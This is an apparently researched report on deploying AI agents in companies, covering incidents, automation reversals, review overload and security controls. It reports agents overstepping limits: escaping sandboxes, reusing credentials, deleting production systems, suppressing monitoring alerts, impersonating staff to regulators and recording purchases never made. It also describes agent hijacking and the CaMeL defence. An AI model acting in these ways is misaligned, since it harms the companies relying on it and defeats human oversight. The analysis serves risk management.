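At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI in November, but those suits concern harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to children and adults in conversation. Some reports count these suits together with California's, which makes the official response to runaway agents look larger than it is. The Next Web points out that Europe's rules on reporting incidents may not cover the research model that did most of the work.

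Hugging Face seems to have suffered no lasting commercial damage. In September Nvidia announced an agreement to buy it for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's staff had detected and contained the intrusion themselves, before they knew whose agents were behind it.

### From the laboratory to the office

OpenAI argues that its commercial products would have behaved differently. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model tries to compromise systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and software that customers get could cut this rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky tool calls before they happen, on some of the July records. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

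These are OpenAI's own results, and it knew what it was looking for. Even if they are right, a company that runs many tasks could still have regular incidents after a hundredfold reduction. For illustration, suppose an unprotected agent oversteps in one task out of 100. With the protections, it would do so in one out of 10,000, and a company that gave its agents 10,000 tasks a month could still expect an average of one incident a month. Nobody has published the real rate for unprotected agents doing office work. It is probably much lower than in ExploitGym, where the agents were assigned to break into things.

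An ordinary company can therefore learn very little from the tests about how often its agents will overstep, but more about the circumstances in which they might. On 8 May an OpenAI agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. This was a routine office task, and OpenAI had not meant to make it impossible. The agent worked on it for a long time, then tried and failed to get out of its sandbox. A few days later another agent needed a missing file and left a note on the shared service asking other agents to upload it, and the message board grew from notes like this.

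Broken links and expired passwords are common in companies. A person who meets one usually asks a colleague, and has some idea of the consequences of using the director's login instead. Writing about PocketOS, Abdelwahab similarly observes that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the software treats them alike, while an agent may not. He adds that an agent tends to keep going where a person who noticed a mistake would usually stop and ask for help. He wrote this in defense of his employer, but it fits the other cases well.

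Protections can also fail in everyday use. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. A customer would rely on such monitoring to notice an incident like the one in July.

The PocketOS, Replit and Muse incidents show that released products can overstep without a hacking test to provoke them. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because no one knows how many similar agents hit a similar obstacle and stopped. People are more likely to post on X about a deleted database than about an agent that asked for help with a password.

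The effect of the reasoning budget suggests that an agent working unattended all night on a task with no solution is riskier than one with two minutes to draft a reply. The first is in much the same position as the agents in ExploitGym. A company can test its own agent in a copy of its systems by giving it a task that can't be finished, leaving a decoy password in a nearby file, and checking whether the agent uses it. As with the rare payment errors, the company would need about 300 trials in which the agent never used the password to be reasonably confident that it does so less than 1 percent of the time, and the result would apply only to that kind of obstacle.

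## Replacing staff and expert judgement too early

A company usually finds out quickly when an agent has deleted its database, but poor answers to customers or slight overpayments for houses can go unnoticed for months, especially if the company has let go of the people who would have caught them. In each case below, a company handed most of a function to an automated system and later reversed that decision, at least in part.

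### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. Its Zillow Offers business bought houses from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Its profits depended on forecasting what each house would sell for months later. Companies did not yet have language-model agents, but Zillow had likewise based large payments on a program's output.

In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. According to Michigan Public (2021), it lost about $304 million because it had paid more for homes than it later expected to sell them for. In November it closed its home-buying business and said it would cut a quarter of its staff, or between 1,300 and 1,600 people, as counts of its workforce differ.

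Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the forecasts. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* reports that Zillow found it too hard to predict prices more than about six months ahead. Two weeks earlier, the company had said it was pausing purchases because labour and supply shortages had left it with a backlog of renovations, according to Newsday's *Zillow to close its home-flipping division, lay off 25% of staff*. The two explanations are compatible, since renovation delays postpone sales and the company then has to forecast prices further ahead.

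Growth in home sales was also slowing. Fortune (2021) cites Bank of America figures for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, roughly the range where Zillow was most active. Sales of these homes were 48 percent higher in May 2021 than a year earlier, but that growth then fell to about 3 percent. Overestimating the whole market makes every offer too high at once, so the errors do not cancel out over thousands of purchases as errors on single houses tend to.

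Even errors on single houses don't cancel out completely, because the owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow makes offers on 100 houses worth $300,000 each, and half the offers are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low, so the average offer is right. If 30 owners accept the high offers and only 10 accept the low ones, Zillow overpays by an average of $7,500 on the houses it buys.

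Whether Zillow's model or its management was at fault is still debatable. Barton's statement partly supports both views, because he said that the forecasts were worse than expected and that continuing to expand would make earnings too volatile. The forecasts seem to have been poor, but management was mostly responsible for the size of the loss, because it decided to buy three times as many homes as it sold in a quarter. If the market forecast was 5 percent too high and the average house cost $350,000, the error would cost $169 million on 9,680 houses. On 500 houses it would cost less than $9 million, and Zillow would have learned the same thing about its model.

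### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, gave much of its customer service work to an AI assistant. According to Customer Experience Dive, the company announced in February 2024 that the assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total. Klarna also claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. The company had stopped hiring, and Gizmodo reports that its headcount fell from 3,800 to 2,000. The chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, described the drop as natural attrition rather than layoffs.

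In May 2025 Siemiatkowski said that Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. According to CXM, he admitted that cost-cutting had driven too much of the automation and had led to "lower quality", and he wanted customers to always be able to reach a human. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that he did not regard this as a reversal on AI. His view is reasonable, because Klarna kept the assistant and the new staff were partly meant to replace thousands of outsourced workers who had been answering customers all along.

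By Klarna's own figures, the assistant handled 2.3 million chats in a month, the work of 700 agents. Over 21 working days, that is about 156 chats per agent per day, or one every three minutes. Even allowing for agents who handle several chats at a time, most of these were probably simple questions. If the remaining 1.15 million chats took 12 minutes each, the assistant would have done only one-third of the work while handling two-thirds of the chats.

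Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) made the mistake of planning job cuts around a new AI voice bot. In July 2025 it told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot on its customer enquiry line (American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*). The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, but its staff disagreed. According to the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, calls were rising, and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones.

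Both could have been right. If customers made 3,000 more calls a week and the bot took 2,000 of them, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer. The bank's figure also looks too small to justify the cuts. Split among 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each a day, so each call would have had to take about 47 minutes to fill a 35-hour week. The bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, but that would have been a forecast rather than a measured saving.

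The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. In August the bank conceded that workloads had increased and that the 45 jobs were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). The bank cancelled the job cuts but kept using AI. Its chief executive apologised, and the workers could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The reversal probably cost the bank little money, because most of the workers had not yet left, but the union pointed out that they had spent weeks not knowing whether they could pay their bills.

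### How an average hides the hard cases

Calls handled and chats completed are easy to measure, but a forgotten password and the theft of someone's life savings count equally in those totals. Suppose a company receives 90,000 easy enquiries and 10,000 hard ones a month. Its staff resolve 92 percent of the easy ones and 85 percent of the hard ones, while an AI system resolves 97 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones.

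| | Easy cases resolved | Hard cases resolved | All cases resolved | Hard cases failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 92% | 85% | 91.3% | 1,500 |
| AI system | 97% | 40% | 91.3% | 6,000 |

Although the averages are identical, four times as many people with hard problems would get no solution from the AI system as from the staff. Some would complain, but others would give up or move to another company, and the AI system might record their chats as completed. A manager who saw only the averages would conclude that the AI system was as good as the staff and much cheaper.

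A company can send the hard cases to people, which is roughly what Klarna decided to do, but this works only if the system can identify those cases and the company still has people who can handle them. Experienced staff know which exceptions the written procedures leave out. A company that shrinks through attrition does not choose who leaves, and the best people may find other jobs soonest. Beginners usually learn on easy cases, so a company that gives all of those to an AI system will find it harder to train replacements.

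The remaining staff have a more tiring job too. A clerk who used to get one hard call an hour may now get only hard calls. If the company still bases its targets on the old average time per call, the clerk will miss them even while doing the work well.

### Taco Bell and unusual customers

The fast-food chain Taco Bell uses voice AI to take drive-through orders. The system was in more than 100 restaurants by late 2024 and more than 500 by mid-2025. Restaurant Business reported that the company initially claimed better order accuracy and shorter waits. By the summer of 2025 the system had taken 2 million orders, and videos of it going wrong were spreading online.

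In the best-known video, a customer asks for 18,000 cups of water. Restaurant Technology News' *How Taco Bell’s AI Drive-Thru Became a Viral Sensation* (2025) describes the system as processing such orders. But IBTimes UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's* reports that it transferred the customer to an employee almost immediately, and that he had asked for the water to make it do so. If so, the safeguard worked, but it also let any customer bypass the AI at will, so the restaurant still needed an employee free to take the order.

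Pranks are a small share of 2 million orders, but a bad order at a drive-through also delays everyone behind it. If an order takes three extra minutes while eight cars wait behind it, the nine customers lose 27 minutes in total, compared with three minutes when nobody is waiting. An average over the whole day would understate the delay at busy times. Taco Bell's technology chief, Dane Mathews, admitted to mixed results, and the company began advising restaurants to monitor the system closely and pair it with staff at busy times.

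Taco Bell has since expanded its use of voice AI. Fox Business' *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus* reports that software from one supplier, Omilia, now runs in more than 890 restaurants in 38 states. Taco Bell says that orders take about the same time as before or less, and that restaurants with the system keep their staff longer. Those claims come from an announcement of the partnership, and the restaurants that adopted the system may already have differed from the rest. Still, Taco Bell kept paying for voice AI after it had failed in public, which suggests that it works well enough with staff nearby.

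### Project Vend

Companies rarely publish what went wrong when they handed a business function to AI, but Anthropic did after letting its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office in 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, supplied the equipment and restocked the shelves.

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and a tablet for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose what to sell and set the prices. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It also had an email tool that appeared to reach wholesalers but reached only Andon Labs.

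The AI agent Claudius lost money. According to Anthropic, one customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When employees began asking for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and buying many of them caused its largest loss.

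Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. One pointed out that a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training to be helpful made it too willing to please.

At the end of March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this.

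Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in a second phase, which used newer models and better tools. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering an item. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow a procedure of checking prices and delivery times before it answered a request. The agent still could not pay for purchases itself, so a person checked each one.

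Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite the manager.

The better results are hard to attribute to any one change, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together and its employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. Employees who kept trying could still mislead the agents. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to go ahead until somebody told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Another convinced Claudius, with no evidence, that colleagues had voted on a name for its manager,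 and Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir was the new chief executive.

Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal reporters test the agent in their newsroom. They talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Profits from customers who mostly behave well are therefore a poor guide to what the shop would lose if customers tried to exploit it.

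### The shop and the café of 2026

Andon Labs later opened a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. It signed a three-year lease and gave $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) reports that in April the shop had no price tags and many candles. By then it had lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, and by September only $60,000 of the original money was left.

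New shops often lose money in their first months, so the losses alone don't show that a human manager would have done better. Luna's handling of its staff is more revealing. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months before, then lost track of it. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its records for the policy and reconsider the employee. People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

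The company's co-founder, Lukas Petersson, nevertheless describes its businesses as having no human decision-makers. He said in June that he did not think humans could run the original vending machine business much better (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He admits that the shop and the café are harder. Andon Labs has begun to offer its software to others, so it has a commercial interest in the claim.

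Before that June interview, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another of its agents, Vendo, by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, which suggests some progress since Claudius. But when dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Petersson said it was very good at one task and less so at a hundred in parallel. A company that tested it with one request at a time would have missed these failures.

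Mona, an AI agent from Andon Labs, runs a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that it ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put its odd purchases on a shelf for customers to see. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports revenue, not profit, of 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in two weeks. It also reports that the agent impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The café could lose its permits over such emails, which makes them more serious than the mistaken orders.

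### How common such failures are

These cases, like the deleted databases, made the news because something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such replacements fail. Some failures also stay hidden. The public learned that CBA had miscounted because a union took the bank to a tribunal. Another company might have cut the same jobs and left its customers waiting longer without disclosing the problem.

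Surveys cover more companies, but they mostly collect managers' opinions. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37 percent of respondents reported any effect of AI on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier, although agents had spread quickly among large companies. That is disappointing, but the figure counts an effect of any size, so a company whose savings tripled counts the same in both years. New users may also have to pay for adopting AI before they see savings.

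An IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives found that only about a quarter of AI projects delivered their promised return (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). A project that fell short may still have been worthwhile if its promised return was inflated. The research firm Gartner forecasts that companies will cancel over 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027.

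A high cancellation rate can be sensible. Suppose a company tries ten projects at $50,000 each and cancels six, and each of the other four saves $200,000 a year. It has spent $500,000 to save $800,000 in the first year. If it had tried only the projects it was sure of, it might have missed some of those four.

A company that waits a year for a better model also gives up any savings from the current one. The accounts-payable agent that saved $28,000 a month, after subtracting the cost of its small mistakes, would save $336,000 in a year if it made no $5 million error. Petersson warns that new companies with almost no staff will undercut existing ones. He may be right about some businesses, but Andon Market is not yet undercutting its competitors.

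The case for moving early is strongest where the company can undo the decision cheaply. CBA could keep workers who had not yet left, but Klarna had to recruit, and Zillow had thousands of houses to sell. A company can often let the AI system take over the work first and cut the jobs later, once it has seen how the hard cases turn out, but it has to keep paying the workers in the meantime. In an invented example, keeping 45 workers at $6,000 each a month costs $270,000 for one extra month. If recruiting and training a replacement costs $30,000, rehiring all 45 would cost $1.35 million. The extra month is worth paying for if it would reveal a mistake and the company thinks the chance of a mistake is above 20 percent. For three extra months, the chance would have to be above 60 percent.

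Petersson suggests that large companies let an AI run a copy of the business alongside the real one to see where the AI fails. This would cost more than a short trial, but staff would still handle the real cases, and the company could compare their decisions with the AI's on the hard ones. Zillow could have done the same by recording its model's offers for a year without buying the houses, then checking what they sold for.

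## When AI output outruns human checking

Staff need time to compare an AI system's decisions with their own and to approve its work. A company can keep all its employees, require a person to approve everything the AI produces, and still do little real checking. Within months, AI can double the amount of work to be checked, while the checkers have the same hours and often know less about the work because they didn't do it themselves.

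Suppose a software team's reviewers can examine 100 changes a week, and developers using AI begin to send them 200. If the reviewers keep to their standards, the backlog grows by 100 changes a week, and after ten weeks a new change has to wait ten weeks for review. Few managers would accept that delay, so the reviewers will probably either approve half the changes without examining them or spend half as long on each one.

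Suppose also that 5 percent of changes contain a serious fault and that a careful review catches 80 percent of those faults. At 100 changes a week, there are five faults and one gets through. At 200 changes, there are ten faults. If the reviewers examine half the changes carefully and approve the rest unread, six faults get through each week. If they skim everything and catch half the faults, five get through. Output has doubled, but five or six times as many faults reach customers, even though a person approved every change. The reviewers could do better by choosing the riskier changes to examine carefully. If the half they examine contains eight of the ten faults, between three and four get through.

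### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a real company in nearly this position. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version.

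The team had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have overstated the tools' effect, because early users had been unusually productive before they adopted AI.

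Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. The team's main estimate of AI's own contribution is lower, at 1.46 times, and some of its alternative methods give lower figures still.

Human review did not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. Since the total had also tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed must have risen about ninefold. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap, and their coverage rose from 19 to about 84 percent of changes.

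The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the pattern is what we would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention.

The expected damage is hard to find. In the invented example, the share of changes that pass review with a fault rises from 1 to 3 percent. A similar rise here should have led developers to undo more of their changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from their first human review to merging, so people were not simply approving them without checking. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught faults that people no longer looked for, or the AI-written code had fewer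 faults to begin with.

The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent, so the share of changes that nobody merged rose from 9 to 15 percent. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which is a little generous. Even a steady rate would not be very reassuring, because it could result from lenient reviewing.

The number of reversals is better evidence, but developers reverse a change only when someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. A security hole could stay in the code for years without affecting the count. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times, and the team could not tell whether the bugs were old or introduced by AI. The study is therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only at one company that was unusually well prepared for AI. Most of the extra output also went into code repositories created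 since 2022, so the study provides little evidence about faster changes to old systems, such as a bank's mainframes.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

Even with enough time, reviewers can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approving a change usually takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation, so the approval screens at many companies probably encourage this bias by accident.

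*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the study measures how radiologists respond to a machine they trust, not how any real product performs.

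A company can't tell whether its reviewers are catching errors by counting how often they agree with the AI. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who approves everything will also be right 95 percent of the time without catching a single error. The company can see what a reviewer adds only by looking at the cases where the AI was wrong.

Other experiments have found much weaker effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at West Point, the US military academy, on an identification task. It defined automation bias as switching from one's first answer to a wrong one recommended by the AI. The rate was 9.0 percent for the public and 3.9 percent for the West Point group. This measure excludes people who missed a problem because the AI raised no alarm, which may be the more common failure among tired reviewers.

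How well people check AI output also depends on who the reviewers are. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. In a small simulation with breast-imaging trainees, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that those with more training were far less likely to follow wrong advice.

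*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of doctors with real patients. A program did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who had not, so the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot. The trial is more realistic than the mammogram study, but it does not show what those doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

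These results give a company some reason to trust reviewers who know the subject and care about the outcome, but less reason to trust a reviewer who has been moved to a new area to clear a backlog. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure worsens automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task.

### Deloitte's invented references

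In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a review of the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government published the report in July. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited nonexistent works and quoted words a judge had never written. According to the Associated Press, one clue was a book attributed to a law professor at his university, with a title well outside her field.

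Deloitte published a corrected version in October that disclosed the use of a language model. It also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte did not say publicly that the model had invented the references, though this is by far the most likely explanation. The government said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

The original report listed about 140 references. At three minutes each, one person could have looked up all of them in a working day, at a small cost for a contract of that size, so a shortage of reviewers is a poor explanation here. Probably nobody thought it necessary. Before language models, a full citation was decent evidence that the writer had at least seen the book, so reviewers could spend their time on the argument instead. A model can produce a convincing citation whether or not the book exists, so reviewers can no longer rely on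 that evidence.

Rudge spotted the false book at a glance only because he knew the professor's work. Looking up titles would have exposed the invented works, but checking whether a real source supports the sentence that cites it takes much longer.

### Amazon's outages and Amazon's explanation

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's cloud division had a 13-hour outage the previous December, after engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes and it chose to delete and rebuild part of a system. The newspaper cited unnamed employees, who also said nobody else had needed to approve the change.

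Amazon disputed the emphasis, saying the outage affected one spending-tracking service in one region of China. It blamed "user error" because an engineer had broader access permissions than intended, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. The accounts differ mainly over what to call the cause. If Amazon's account is right, the agent used the engineer's excess access and no second person checked what it did.

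The second report, in March, concerned Amazon's shopping site, where customers could not complete purchases for several hours. The Financial Times cited an internal briefing note that linked a series of incidents partly to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI. In that case, it said, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

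Amazon has an interest in the answer because it sells Kiro, but the newspaper did not show that AI-written code had brought down the shop. Neither side has published the records of the changes. Even by Amazon's account, an engineer acted on an AI tool's wrong suggestion, and a reviewer who looked only at the code might have found nothing odd.

### The outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, technical failures interrupted Microsoft's email service, flights across the United States, payments at JPMorgan Chase, several Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Many people feared a cyberattack, but officials pointed to hurried software repairs, known as patches. By their account, AI models had found so many flaws in existing software that staff at companies and agencies were installing patches faster than they could test them.

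The number of patches has grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Suppose one patch in 2,000 causes an outage even after full testing. A company that installs 170 patches a month would have about one such outage a year. At 1,400 a month it would have about eight, and more if it also cut testing short.

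The evidence that patches were to blame is much stronger for some of these outages than for others. The operators' explanations below come mostly from the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’*, with details on Microsoft from Deutscher's *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (2026).

| Outage | Operator's explanation | Who specifically blamed patching |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email, 12 November | Two software bugs, one of them three months old | Nobody with direct knowledge |
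| Flights, 13 November | A newly installed router and a data overload | Nobody with direct knowledge |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | An internal software bug | Senator Mark Warner's office, the Treasury Secretary, unnamed sources |
| NSA network, 17 November | "Scheduled routine maintenance" | Warner's office, unnamed sources |
| Apple, 17 November | An unspecified internal update | Nobody with direct knowledge |

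A spokesperson for Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages, according to Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026). Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately given Congress the same explanation, though Stanciuc notes that her own publication had not verified this. Anne Neuberger, a former national security official, said only that she suspected a botched patch had caused the NSA outage, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*.

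eju.tv's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse por temor a una oleada* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that JPMorgan had to withdraw a faulty update to its mainframes. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a television interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that patching may cause glitches and compared JPMorgan's trouble to a sore arm after a vaccination. But the bank has not said publicly that the update was a security patch, or that AI had found the flaw it was meant to repair.

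The number of separate failures is also uncertain. Forlini lists Bank of America among the banks that suffered outages, but Daitzman's *A Week of Failures Exposes America's Digital Fragility* reports that the bank said its own systems had worked normally. Chase's failure could delay payments to and from other banks, so those banks' customers may have been seeing the effects of the same fault.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told Congress there was no sign that the outages were related. He also said companies were patching on a much larger scale than before. Both can be true, because a shared pressure to hurry can make unconnected failures more frequent. The chief executive of one AI safety company told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable". That claim is hard to judge without knowing how many large outages occur in an ordinary week.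 Reporters also look harder for the next outage after the first makes the news.

In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said she was "fairly confident" in the patching explanation. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained in the same report that no one had fully explained anything. He is right about the flights, since the transport secretary said four days afterwards that the root cause was still unclear.

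If hurried patching was to blame, the people doing it may have had good reason to hurry. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Google warned that week that hackers were using AI to study updates and build attacks from them automatically. A company therefore remains exposed while it tests a patch. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test updates fully, but he compared the disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack. He expects fewer patches as companies fix the underlying faults.

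Companies have some choice about which flaws to patch first. Attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of the roughly 100,000 software flaws disclosed in 2026, or 1.4 percent, according to a security researcher quoted in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026). Nobody can identify all of those flaws in advance, but a company that patches the most likely targets first has more time to test the other patches. Companies can also pay for more checking. Bank of America has hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model exposed. But new contractors may need to be taught which old systems depend on which.

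The federal bank regulator plans to examine JPMorgan's outage and check whether the bank gave it correct information. The bank's change records should show what the withdrawn update was for, who or what found the flaw, and how long anyone tested the repair.

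## Limiting what an agent can do

A company that can't check everything an agent does can still limit the damage if a thief hijacks the agent or the agent makes a mistake. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, suggests looking at an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can finish before it needs another independent decision. For the accounts-payable agent as first described, that is a $50,000 payment to any account number, repeated until somebody notices.

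### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a user or program only the access its present task needs. In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. In one of its invented scenarios, which resembles that of the accounts-payable agent, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action ran under the agent's own identity.

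If each tool had its own narrow credential, the attacker would have gained only the access the minor tool needed. The main drawback is the staff time needed to work out what each task requires and to revise the list when the task changes. Permissions can also widen without anyone choosing to widen them. OpenAI points out that a connector that only reads data today may gain a write function in an update, and recommends blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them. Even with the narrowest credentials, an agent that pays suppliers can still pay the wrong one.

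Credentials that expire within minutes or hours limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. The thief who took Drift's tokens exported data for ten days. If the tokens had expired after an hour and the thief couldn't renew them, he would have had to keep stealing new ones. Short-lived credentials don't help against a hijacked agent, because it misuses its credential during its own task. Staff also still need an emergency stop that lets them both end an agent's task and cancel its token. OpenAI notes that ending the task may leave the token working in another service, while cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way.

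A separate test system lets an agent make mistakes on data that nobody depends on. It offers little protection if somebody leaves a credential for the live system in it, as PocketOS did. The company also has to keep the test data realistic, because an agent that does well on tidy records may fail on real ones.

Spending limits belong in the payment system, since a model can fail to follow a limit that appears only in its instructions. A limit on each payment doesn't stop a thief from taking many small ones, so the company also needs a limit on the daily total. These limits also delay large legitimate payments, which have to wait for a person to approve them.

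Backups help only if the agent's credentials can't delete them. The same applies to logs, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping agents in environments where they can't write to the logs. A backup restores deleted records but doesn't undo a theft. It also lacks anything entered since the last copy, so a company that copies its ledger nightly could lose a day's entries, and restoring the rest would take time.

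### CaMeL

None of these measures prevents an outsider's text from determining what the agent does with its remaining permissions. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), is the best-known attempt to prevent this. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. Suppose a clerk asks a CaMeL agent to pay invoice 4471 if it matches an approved order.

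1. A planning model receives the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: find the email about invoice 4471, extract the amount and account number, look up the order, compare them, and pay if they match.
2. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs this plan line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
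3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the amount and the account number. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything it calculates from a tagged value inherits the tag.
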